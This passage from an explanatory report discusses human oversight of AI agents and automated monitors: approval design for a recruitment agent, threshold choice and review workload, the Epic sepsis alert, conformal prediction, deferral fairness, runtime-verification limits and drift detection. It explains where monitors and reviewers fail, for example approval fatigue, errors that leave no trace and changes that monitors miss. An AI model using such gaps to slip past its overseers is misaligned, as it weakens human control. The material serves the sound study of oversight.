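Nannini and colleagues argue that the rules for an agent depend on where it operates, what it does to the outside world and whose rights this affects, and not on how it works internally. They want providers to start with a complete list of the agent's external actions, along with the data, connected systems and people involved. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether a recruitment agent as a whole has human oversight. Looking up a free hour in a calendar and rejecting an applicant carry very different risks, even if the same model does both. A deployer might divide up the work as follows:

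| Action | Possible harm | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Read an application | Little, if the data go no further | Fixed rule |
| Propose an interview time | An inconvenience, easily corrected | Fixed rule |
| Rank the applicants | A mistaken or unfair place in the ranking | Repeated sampling and a grader, with a reviewer for flagged cases |
| Send a rejection | The applicant loses the chance of a job | Approval by a reviewer |

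One objection to requiring approval for each action is that it multiplies requests. With 1,900 rejections among 2,000 applicants, a reviewer who spent two minutes on each rejection would need about 63 hours. Anthropic notes that its permission requests require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. If people approve more readily as requests pile up, as the testers did, extra requests for harmless actions make them more likely to approve a harmful one.

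One response is to ask users for approval less often, and for larger units of work. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests for single actions. People clearly engage more with plans, although they may reject many of them over taste rather than safety. Another response is to let a classifier handle routine cases. When the classifier blocks an action in auto mode, the agent looks for a safer way to continue, and it turns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

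Blocking actions that look harmful works less well for recruitment. An agent that has misread a CV may never trigger a block, because a polite rejection email looks harmless. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to important infrastructure, and rejecting an applicant warrants similar attention from a person.

The objection is strongest when the reviewer has to approve each technical step. She could instead approve the decision to reject an applicant, with the relevant lines of the CV and the reasons for the ranking shown alongside it. The agent could then write and send the email and close the file without further approval. She would make one decision per applicant and have a chance to notice that the nurse's job never ended.

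## Turning a score into a flag: thresholds, false alarms and workload

Most of the monitors described so far produce a number, such as a confidence score or a semantic entropy. Someone has to choose the threshold at which that number triggers a flag. If the monitor flags even mildly suspicious outputs, it misses few errors but raises many false alarms. Flagging only highly suspicious outputs has the opposite effect. Researchers often report how well a score separates good outputs from bad ones across all possible thresholds, but a deployer has to pick a single threshold, and that choice determines how many reviewers the deployer needs.

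### Weighing a possible error against the cost of review

Suppose a monitor estimates that an output is wrong with probability p. Let H be the harm that a review would avoid if the output is in fact wrong, and c the cost of the review, which the deployer pays whether or not the reviewer finds anything. Without a review, the expected avoidable harm is p × H. Flagging the output is therefore worthwhile when

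p × H > c, or equivalently p > c / H

Suppose, using invented prices, that a review takes six minutes and the reviewer costs €40 an hour, so the cost of a review, c, is €4. If catching an error avoids €200 of harm, the monitor should flag every output with more than a 2% chance of being wrong. About 49 in 50 outputs just above that threshold will be correct, but reviewing them still costs less on average than the harm it avoids.

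Outputs can also differ in how much harm they would cause. An output with a 3% chance of causing €200 of harm has an expected harm of €6, while one with a 1% chance of causing €2,000 has an expected harm of €20. The latter should rank higher, but a monitor that ranks outputs by probability alone would rank it lower.

The rule goes back to machines that read printed characters. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), Chow let such a machine reject a character instead of guessing, weighted the consequences of each decision, and looked for the policy with the lowest expected loss. Under Chow's rule, the machine rejects a character if the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from rejecting. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a two-class example where the loss is 1 for an error and 0.2 for a rejection.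 The classifier answers if one class has a probability above 80%, so 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. A survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), adds that the loss from rejecting has to be greater than the loss from a correct answer and smaller than the loss from a wrong one. Otherwise, the machine should reject everything or nothing.

Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. In the example above, if a monitor assigned a 1% risk to outputs that were wrong 5% of the time, nobody would review them, even though their true risk is above the 2% threshold.

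It also needs a value for each error and each review, in the same unit. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, point out that a common unit may not exist, as is usual when errors affect a patient's health and reviews take working hours. They consider two alternatives. A deployer can fix the highest acceptable error rate among unreviewed outputs and review as few as possible, or it can fix the number of reviews and minimise the error rate among the rest. They prove that the best policy in both cases is to review the outputs whose expected loss is above some cut-off. With a fixed number of reviews, the monitor's probabilities can be wrong as long as they rank the outputs correctly.

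### Ten thousand outputs a day

If a system produces 10,000 outputs a day and 200 are wrong, a monitor with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% would catch 160 errors and miss 40. It would also flag 10% of the 9,800 acceptable outputs, or 980. Reviewers would receive 1,140 flags, of which 14% would be actual errors. At six minutes each, reviewing them would take 114 hours a day, enough work for about 14 people on eight-hour shifts without a break.

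A false-alarm rate of 10% may sound low, but there are 49 acceptable outputs for every wrong one. For a base rate b, a sensitivity s and a false-alarm rate f,

precision = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

For half the flags to be real at the same sensitivity, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.6%.

The deployer could also run the monitor at other thresholds. The table adds a looser and a stricter one, with invented rates.

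| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Flags | Real flags | Misses | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 95% | 30% | 3,130 | 190 (6%) | 10 | 313 |
| Middle | 80% | 10% | 1,140 | 160 (14%) | 40 | 114 |
| Strict | 50% | 3% | 394 | 100 (25%) | 100 | 39 |

Moving from the strict threshold to the middle one adds 746 flags and catches 60 more errors. At €4 per review, finding each of these errors costs about €50, far less than the €200 of harm it would have caused. Moving from the middle threshold to the loose one adds 1,990 flags and catches 30 more errors, at about €265 each, which is more than the harm prevented. The loose threshold's average cost of €66 per error caught is misleading because it includes the errors that the stricter thresholds already catch for less.

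Suppose the developers improve the system so that only 20 outputs a day are wrong. At the middle threshold, the monitor catches 16 of them and misses 4, but it also flags 998 of the 9,980 acceptable outputs. Of the 1,014 flags, only 1.6% are real errors, and reviewing them all takes 101 hours. Errors have fallen by 90%, but the workload has fallen by only 11%. Reviewers now need more than six hours to find each real error, up from 43 minutes, and finding errors so rarely can make them less attentive. By the cost rule, the middle threshold is no longer worthwhile, since the reviews cost €4,056 a day and avoid €3,200 of harm. The strict threshold would cost about €1,240 a day and avoid €2,000 of harm. A deployer should therefore reconsider its threshold when the system gets better, as well as when it gets worse.

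### When there are only 40 hours

If the deployer can pay for only 40 hours of review a day, its reviewers can open 400 of the 1,140 flags. If they take them in order of arrival and errors are spread evenly over the day, they will see about 56 errors. Nobody will open the flags on another 104 errors, and the monitor will miss the remaining 40. Reviewers therefore see only 28% of the errors, even though the monitor has a sensitivity of 80%.

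With the strict threshold, reviewers spend almost the same time and see 100 errors. This is the fixed-capacity policy that Franc and colleagues describe, in which reviewers start with the cases that have the highest expected loss and stop when their time runs out.

If outputs take effect unless someone stops them, the 740 flagged outputs that nobody opened will take effect too, and the log will show that the monitor had flagged them. If each flagged output has to wait for a decision, the queue grows by 74 hours of work every day. A daily quota avoids both problems on a normal day, but it stays the same when errors rise. If a fault makes 2,000 outputs wrong, the reviewers will still open only 400.

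### The Epic sepsis alert

American hospitals faced this problem with alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs fast treatment. The software company Epic released its Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model assesses patients rather than the outputs of another AI system, but its alerts create the same kind of work as a monitor's flags.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%). The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis, and in most of those, clinicians had given antibiotics in time. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, about one for every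 38 stays with an alert.

According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic responded that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would be appropriate for attending physicians and nurses. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it could only have increased the number of missed sepsis cases.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the university had already paused the alerts once, in April 2020, after nurses complained that there were too many. This was three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient. The model may have become less accurate on the new mix of patients. But even accurate alerts can be disruptive when a hospital is short of staff and beds.

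In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can tune on their own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found it better than the first version at every site. At a sensitivity of 60%, between 13% and 26% of the visits with an alert involved sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version. The table shows the results by site. The last column gives the number of alerts for each case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours.

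| Health system | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Sepsis rate | False-alarm rate | Precision per visit | Alerts per case within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 4.1% | 17% | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 6.4% | 12% | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 3.5% | 6% | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 1.8% | 4% | 20% | 21 |

MetroHealth had the lowest false-alarm rate of the four, but its precision was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common among its patients. The thresholds also differed widely. A hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more cases or receive many more alerts than it expected.

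These figures leave out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because the model's scores are unreliable at that point. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as misses lowers the sensitivity there from 60% to 42%.

Precision also depends on whether one counts hospital stays or individual predictions, since the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version without local tuning on 31,951 stays in three hospitals around Boston. They found six false alarms for every real one when they counted each stay once, and 24 when they assessed the predictions hour by hour, which is closer to what clinicians experience.

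Hospitals often mute further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues found that muting for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, though precision would stay low. Tuttle and colleagues found that the model ranked a moment shortly before sepsis above another moment 62% of the time without muting, but only 53% of the time with it, barely better than chance. They suspect that early false alarms triggered muting that silenced alerts closer to the onset of sepsis.

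The alert has improved since 2021, but most of its alarms are still false. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version for live predictions, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to show whether the new version saves lives.

### Setting a threshold on past cases

A deployer can choose a fixed threshold with held-out data, meaning past cases with known answers that played no part in training. It calculates the monitor's score for each case, tries every possible cut-off, and keeps the one that does best on some measure. One such measure is the g-mean:

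g-mean = √(sensitivity × (1 − false-alarm rate))

A monitor that flags everything or nothing has a g-mean of 0. But the g-mean does not depend on the base rate of errors. In the example with 10,000 outputs, the middle threshold has a g-mean of 0.85 whether there are 200 errors a day or 20, although the reviews are worth doing only when there are 200.

A more serious problem is that held-out data contain only the kinds of trouble that have already occurred or that someone has thought of. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested how thresholds perform on unforeseen kinds. They built 24 monitors for image classifiers and exposed each to nine threats, including new classes, blurred pictures and adversarial attacks. They set the thresholds on four collections of pictures: ordinary ones alone, ordinary ones plus the threat used in the test, ordinary ones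 plus the other eight threats, and ordinary ones plus all nine.

The thresholds worked best when the data used to set them included the threat the monitor would later face and no others. This is the least realistic case, because developers who know about a threat would normally train the model on it. When the threat was unknown, adding a variety of other threats to the data didn't help, and using ordinary pictures with the g-mean worked better. Dang and colleagues suggest that the mixture spread the scores so widely that the threshold ended up in the wrong place. Foreknowledge helped consistently, but their statistical tests compare ranks and so don't measure by how much.

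Many researchers set the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of correct answers. In the same experiments, this rule did worse than an optimised threshold on measures that balance misses against false alarms. With 9,800 acceptable outputs a day, this rule would fix false alarms at about 490 but set no limit on misses.

### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction turns a model's single answer into a set of possible answers, and uses past cases to determine how large the set has to be. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, describe the general procedure. Suppose a hospital wants the right diagnosis to be in the set at least 90% of the time, and has 99 scans with known diagnoses that it did not use for training:

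1. For each scan, it subtracts the softmax score of the right diagnosis from 1. A high result means that the model did badly.
2. It sorts the 99 results and takes the 90th smallest, say 0.80. (With n past cases and a permitted error rate α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.)
3. For a new scan, it puts every diagnosis into the set for which 1 minus the softmax score is at most 0.80. In other words, the score has to be at least 0.20.

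If the model scores a new scan 0.75 for a tumour, 0.22 for a cyst and 0.03 for healthy tissue, the set contains the tumour and the cyst. If the scores are 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, it contains only the tumour. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to get flags from such sets, in which the system acts on the answer if there is only one and a person chooses if there are several.

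The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the 99 old scans and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new scan's result is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the set contains the right diagnosis. The guarantee holds even with a poor model, although the sets become large. *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) notes that no other assumption is necessary. But exchangeability can fail when the hospital buys a new scanner or begins to treat different patients, so unforeseen changes are a problem here too.

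The 90% is an average over all cases and doesn't apply to the single-answer sets alone. Suppose 600 of 1,000 scans get one answer and 400 get several. About 100 sets may lack the right diagnosis, and all 100 could be among the 600 that no person sees, which would give those 600 an error rate of 17%. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) explains that an exact guarantee for every kind of case is generally impossible without strong assumptions about the data. It also mentions newer methods that use past cases to set the deferral threshold itself and guarantee an overall error rate.

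The guarantee also averages over all the past cases the hospital might have collected. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) point out that a hospital will probably calibrate once and then use that calibration for many patients. They tested this on images of colon tissue with a target of 90%. When they calibrated on only ten images, 19% of the calibrations produced sets that contained the right answer less than 85% of the time. This is close to the theoretical figure, because the cut-off is then the highest of the ten results, and the probability that all ten fall within the lowest 85% of possible results is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. When they calibrated on 200 images, none of the calibrations fell below 85%.

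Recent clinical work reports similar gaps between overall results and results for specific groups. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) could certify its overall safety claim for a collection of skin images at a limit of 5%, but the data did not support the same claim for squamous cell carcinoma, one of the cancers in the collection. At a limit of 1%, it could not certify the overall claim for any of its three datasets.

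Prediction sets can help the person who makes the final choice. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), a study with 600 paid participants, people classified more accurately with conformal sets than with fixed-length lists or no help. They weren't consistently faster, so a deployer short of reviewing hours shouldn't count on sets to save time.

### Allowing for the reviewer's own errors

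Reviewers make mistakes too, and in some cases they are wrong more often than the model. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes learning to defer, in which developers train the model together with a second component that assigns each case to the model or to a reviewer. The training accounts for the reviewers' accuracy and the cost of their time.

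In a simple version, let m be the probability that the model is wrong about a case, r the probability that the reviewer would be wrong, and H the harm from a wrong decision. Leaving the case to the model costs m × H on average, and giving it to the reviewer costs r × H + c. The reviewer should therefore get the case when

m − r > c / H

Suppose c / H is 2%, as before. On a blurred scan, the model has a 30% chance of being wrong and the reviewer 35%, so the case stays with the model. On a clear scan of a rare condition, the model has a 10% chance of being wrong and the reviewer 3%, so it goes to the reviewer. A threshold of 20% on the model's own uncertainty would get both cases the wrong way round. (For the blurred scan, the best choice is probably neither of them but a new scan.)

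Estimating r is difficult because the deployer needs past cases with both a reviewer's decision and a known right answer, and enough of them to tell which kinds of case its reviewers handle well. The estimates can go out of date when the reviewers change or their caseload doubles.

Two papers from 2026 also include the reviewer's errors in the evaluation. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction* argues that existing methods of learning to defer use uncalibrated outputs or treat all errors as equally costly. It combines conformal sets with explicit costs, and uses the cost of review and the expert's error rate to derive when deferral breaks even. *READY or Not*, about software agents in companies, argues against judging a system by how often it defers, because this rate doesn't show what happens to the deferred cases. It estimates the outcome of the human review and rates the reliability of the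 system and the people together.

### Unequal errors between groups

A threshold can lower the average error rate and still leave one group of people with most of the remaining errors. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested classifiers that answer only when their confidence is above a threshold and leave other cases to someone else. On all five datasets, raising the threshold made the remaining answers more accurate on average, but accuracy for the worst group rose less or even fell. In a dataset of sentence pairs, withholding half of the answers raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the second-worst, widening the gap from 12 to 20 percentage points. In a dataset of photos labelled by hair colour, the worst group's accuracy fell.

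In their chest X-ray example, a model may learn to recognise chest tubes instead of fluid around the lungs, because doctors often treat the fluid with a tube. It will then be confidently wrong about patients who have fluid but no tube, who may be the ones not yet treated. A confidence threshold lets these errors pass and sends the reviewer other cases, in which the model's confidence is low. Jones and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by first training models to be about equally accurate for all groups, which requires knowing who belongs to which group in the training data.

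Later work examines the opposite risk, that a system defers decisions about some groups too often. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that a model's uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups, so deferral can amplify existing disparities. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) makes a similar criticism about small subgroups and proposes withholding a prediction only where the data contradict both possible answers. Deferring too often may make people in a group wait longer for a decision, while deferring too rarely exposes them to the system's confident mistakes.

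Deferral rates do not always differ between groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict how pupils will answer maths questions and that defer 20% of cases overall. The rate was between 19% and 22% for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender. It rose with age, from 15–18% in years 5 to 8 to 22–29% in years 9 to 11, probably because older pupils get harder questions. But equal deferral rates would not have revealed the problem with the chest X-rays, so a deployer also has to compare the errors among the cases that were not deferred.

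Prediction sets can widen accuracy gaps between groups even when a person decides every case. In randomised trials on three tasks, Cresswell and colleagues found that sets improved people's accuracy more for some groups of cases than for others. Calibrating separately for each group, so that the sets contained the right answer equally often, made the gaps larger. Groups on which the model is less accurate need longer sets to reach the same coverage, and longer sets are less helpful to the person choosing from them. Cresswell and colleagues recommend aiming for sets of similar size across groups. Separate calibration also leaves less data for each group, and a group with only ten past cases would have the one-in-five risk of poor coverage that Kladny and colleagues measured.

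## What a monitor's verdicts can and cannot establish

Wherever the deployer sets the threshold, the monitor flags some outputs and lets the others pass. People may use its verdicts to support four different claims:

- This output is bad.
- This output is good.
- The system is working as intended.
- The system is safe.

The strength of a flag as evidence that an output is bad depends on the monitor. If the monitor applies a definite rule, for example that a quoted line must appear in the CV, a flag can prove that the output broke the rule. If it compares a score with a threshold, a flag only raises the probability that the output is wrong. In the example with 10,000 outputs a day, 200 of them wrong, a flag at the middle threshold raised that probability from 2% to 14%.

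An unflagged output is probably acceptable, but mainly because nearly all outputs are. In the same example, 98% of all outputs were acceptable, compared with 99.5% of unflagged outputs (8,820 of 8,860).

The claims that a system is working as intended and that it is safe are about more than single outputs. Whether it is working as intended depends partly on what someone intended and on outputs it has not produced yet. Whether it is safe also depends on what people do with its outputs. For example, a doctor may catch a wrong diagnosis before it does harm, or get a correct one too late to help the patient. A monitor can provide evidence for both claims, but that evidence supports them only together with further assumptions.

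### What a finite observation can settle

Runtime verification, the branch of computer science that studies monitors, describes a system's behaviour as a run, a sequence of events that may continue forever. A monitor observes only the beginning of a run. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) therefore uses three verdicts. The verdict is true if every possible continuation of the events so far satisfies the requirement, false if no continuation does, and inconclusive otherwise.

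The table applies this to a recruitment agent.

| Requirement | Can events confirm it? | Can events refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never deletes an application | No | Yes, when it deletes one |
| This applicant eventually gets an answer | Yes, when the answer arrives | No |
| Every application, now or in future, eventually gets an answer | No | No |
| Every application gets an answer within 30 days | No | Yes, when 30 days pass without one |

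After a million events without a deletion, the verdict on the first requirement is still inconclusive, because the agent could delete an application next. A green light on the reviewer's screen would therefore mean "no violation so far".

*Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (Bauer, 2010) uses a requirement like the third as an example of one that no monitor can settle. However long an application has waited, it may still be answered, and even if every application so far has been answered, a later one may not be. Adding a deadline lets the monitor prove a violation, but not that the requirement will always be met.

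A requirement is monitorable if a verdict always remains possible, meaning that every finite sequence of events u has a finite continuation v such that u followed by v confirms or refutes the requirement. Only the third of the four requirements in the table fails this test. However, a monitorable requirement may never receive a verdict. For example, if the agent never violates the ban on deletions, the monitor for that ban stays inconclusive forever.

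Pnueli and Zaks introduced monitorability in 2006 and defined it for a requirement together with the events already observed. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) points out that this leaves two ways to apply it to a requirement alone. On the more common reading, a verdict must be possible after every sequence of events. On the weaker reading, it must be possible after at least one. Suppose a rule demands that the agent start with a valid certificate and that every application from then on eventually get an answer. If the certificate is missing, the first event shows that the rule has been broken. If it is valid, no later events can establish whether the rule is met, so the deployer gains nothing by keeping the monitor running. The rule is therefore monitorable only on the weaker reading.

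The verdicts on two requirements also don't always determine the verdict on their combination. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) gives an example that amounts to "at some point the queue is empty, or at some point it is not". The whole statement is true before anything has happened, although each half is still inconclusive. For most other pairs of inconclusive requirements, the combination is inconclusive too. A dashboard that stores only one verdict per requirement therefore can't compute the verdict on "A or B" when both are inconclusive. Amjad and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping track of all the sequences that would settle each requirement.

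They also give a new, computer-checked proof of a classic theorem. Any requirement on a single run combines a safety part (something bad never happens) with a liveness part (something good eventually happens). No finite observation can refute the liveness part, so whenever a monitor does refute a requirement, the system has violated the safety part. (Safety has a narrower meaning here than in the claim that a system is safe.)

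### Faults that leave no trace

So far the monitor has had access to every event. In *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes, Bollig (2026) describes systems in which the error itself is invisible and an observer has to infer it from other signals:

- In one system, a visible signal appears two steps after every error and at no other time. The observer learns of each error almost at once.
- In another, the visible events are the same with and without an error. No observer can ever detect one.
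- In another, the signal follows every error eventually, but there is no limit on the delay. The observer will learn of each error, but silence never proves that there was none, however long it lasts.

A tumour that a model misses on a scan may resemble the last case. Symptoms will eventually reveal it, but a patient who has no symptoms after six months could still have a tumour.

Knowledge of a system's design can make stronger verdicts possible. Bollig describes a system that sends exactly one special signal per run, either "error" or "recovered". Once "recovered" arrives, the monitor can confirm that no error will ever occur, which it could not do by observation alone. This verdict depends on the description of the system being right, and nobody has such a description of a large neural network.

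### Requirements that compare several runs

Suppose Alexa, the applicant with the suspiciously low score, gets 40 points out of 100. One scoring system would give her invented counterpart 41 points, and another would give the counterpart 80. Alexa's run is identical under both systems, so a monitor that observes only her run has to return the same verdict on both, although only one treats her unfairly. The same applies to robustness, the requirement that a small change to the input should not produce a very different output. A single picture and its label don't show what label a slightly brighter picture would have received.

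Requirements that relate several runs to one another are called hyperproperties. The fairness monitor can prove a violation of the rule that similar people get similar scores, because two runs are enough to refute it, but it can't prove that there are no violations. For some other hyperproperties, a monitor can't reach a verdict either way. One example is the rule that for every woman the system rejects, it also rejects some man with a similar record. A rejected woman without a match doesn't refute the rule, because the system may reject a similar man later. Even if every woman rejected so far has a match, the next one may not, so the rule isn't confirmed.

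Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, discuss a security requirement that users who see only public information should not be able to tell that a run began in a secret state. Every run must therefore look the same to them as some run that began in a public state. Again, a match that hasn't appeared yet could always turn up later. They address this with a generator, a function that constructs the comparison runs so that the monitor doesn't have to wait for them. If the generator produces every run that could begin in a public state, and none matches the observed run, the monitor has proved a violation.

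The generator may also produce runs that never occur. One of these might match the observed run and hide a violation, but it can't cause a false alarm. Leaving out a real run is worse, because the monitor might then report a violation even though a match exists. The invented applicants in the fairness monitor serve a similar purpose, although the scoring system itself supplies their scores. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (2019) uses a related approach that combines the monitor's observations with an approximate model of the system.

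### What it means to find no errors

Deployers rarely need certainty that a system never errs. They may be content to know that errors are rare, and for that they can check a random sample. Suppose a reviewer checks n outputs and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, and the outputs are independent of one another, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the error rate, the less likely the result. The rate at which its probability is just 5% follows from

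(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

If the reviewer finds no errors in a sample of n, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. *Missing data as data* credits this rule of three to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. At other confidence levels, the 3 becomes −ln(1 − confidence), which is about 4.6 at 99%. If the reviewer finds one error, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/n.

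Medical researchers use the rule to put an upper limit on the rate of a side effect. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients who received a painkiller. If none had liver trouble, the true rate would be below 3/1,250, or 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases in a group this size, so they also planned comparison groups to judge whether the painkiller was responsible.

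In the example with 10,000 outputs, 40 of the 8,860 unflagged ones are wrong, or 0.45%. If a reviewer checks 300 of these at random, the probability of finding no errors is

(1 − 40/8,860)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26

So on about one day in four, she would find no errors. She could then correctly say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the unflagged outputs are wrong, but she could not conclude that the monitor misses nothing, because it misses 40 errors a day. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, she would have to check about 640 outputs, which would take 64 hours at six minutes each.

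The calculation also assumes that she recognises every error she comes across. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the reviewer recognises only half of the errors in her sample, the limit doubles to 6/n, or 2% for 300 outputs. The sample has to come from the unflagged outputs, too. (How to run such checks as a regular programme is a separate matter.)

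Checking a sample of outputs can't establish very low failure rates. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to check three million outputs without finding an error to show that fewer than one in a million is wrong. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) makes the general point about aircraft software. A common target for such software is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating this takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine and 340 years on a thousand. Running several separately written programs side by side doesn't avoid the problem, because someone would have to show that they don't fail together. Language models that check one another raise the same difficulty, since they share many errors.

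In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini gave another way to see the limit in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose an observer begins with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for t hours without failing. On standard assumptions, the probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is

t / (t + s)

After a year without failure, the chance of another such year is therefore only about 50%. Being 99% sure of the coming year requires a record of 99 years without failure. Anyone who claims more confidence from a shorter record must be relying on other evidence, such as knowledge of the design, and has to defend that evidence separately.

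### Changes that inputs and outputs don't reveal

Checking a sample requires knowing the correct answers, which are often unavailable while a system is in use. A monitor can still detect a change in the inputs, which Naveed and colleagues call data drift. Concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers, is much harder to detect.

Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts flu whenever a patient has both fever and a cough. In the model's second winter, a new virus causes the same symptoms.

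| Patients | Number each winter | Model's answer | Flu in first winter | Flu in second winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With fever and cough | 300 | Flu | 240 | 90 |
| Others | 700 | No flu | 35 | 35 |

In the first winter, the model is wrong about 95 patients, 60 with fever and a cough and 35 others. In the second, it is wrong about 245. But the symptoms and the model's answers are the same in both winters, so any calculation that uses only these data gives the same result both times. If a monitor without test results raises an alarm in the second winter, it must also have raised one in the first.

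The inputs can also change harmlessly. Suppose that in a third winter only 100 of the 1,000 patients have fever and a cough, and flu is as common within each group as in the first winter. The model then makes just 65 errors, but a monitor that tracks symptoms would report a large change.

*Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (2024) describes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the old and new distributions of a quantity, as a common tool for tracking such changes. In the flu example, the test would flag the harmless third winter and miss the harmful second one.

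Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, try to separate harmful changes in the inputs from harmless ones. Their method, D3M, relies on disagreement between plausible versions of the same model:

1. During training, the last layer of the network learns a range of plausible scores for each input instead of a single set.
2. The program takes a batch of familiar inputs and draws many alternative sets of answers from this range. It records the largest share of answers in any set that differ from the model's own, and repeats this for many batches.
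3. In use, it does the same with a batch of new inputs. It raises an alarm if the largest share is unusually high, for example above 90% of the recorded values.

The alternatives should disagree most where the training data leave the answer open, and the model should be more likely to be wrong there. Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three public datasets on which the model's performance was known to have dropped, and kept false alarms on familiar data below 10%. With batches of 50 inputs, D3M detected the drop 69% of the time for heart disease records from other hospitals, 74% for a new collection of everyday photos and 99% for tissue images from other hospitals. With batches of 10, the detection rates were 38%, 40% and 89%. The heart disease results varied widely from one training run to the next.

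They also used hospital records to predict which patients would die within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 performed almost as well on later patients, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added other age groups to the test data, performance fell, and both D3M and the methods they compared it with raised alarms.

The theory behind D3M assumes that the right answer for a given input has not changed. D3M could therefore detect that a hospital now treats older patients for whom the model predicts poorly, but not the new virus. The hospital records don't test this assumption, since the drop in performance came from a change in who the patients were.

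Knowing the correct answers for even a few cases makes a drop in accuracy much easier to detect. In the flu example, laboratory tests on 30 patients with fever and a cough would find about 6 wrong answers in the first winter and 21 in the second. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) presents CDSeer, a method that detects concept drift with a small number of manually checked cases. On one company's data, it needed 99% fewer checked cases than the best earlier method, and its alarms were more precise.

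### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

For some decisions, the deployer never learns the right answer. Suppose the university admits 500 of its 4,096 applicants and 450 of them do well. It never learns how the 3,596 rejected applicants would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decisions being evaluated also determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

The university knows that it wrongly admitted 50 people, or 1.2% of all applicants. Its total error rate could be anywhere from 1.2%, if every rejected applicant would have failed, to 89%, if every one of them would have done well. Its records would be the same in either case. The true rate is surely somewhere in between, but that judgement comes from general knowledge about applicants, not from monitoring.

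The success rate of admitted students can improve while the decisions get worse. If the university had admitted only the 200 highest scorers and 190 of them had done well, the success rate would have been 95% instead of 90%. But it would have turned away 260 people who did well under the more generous policy.

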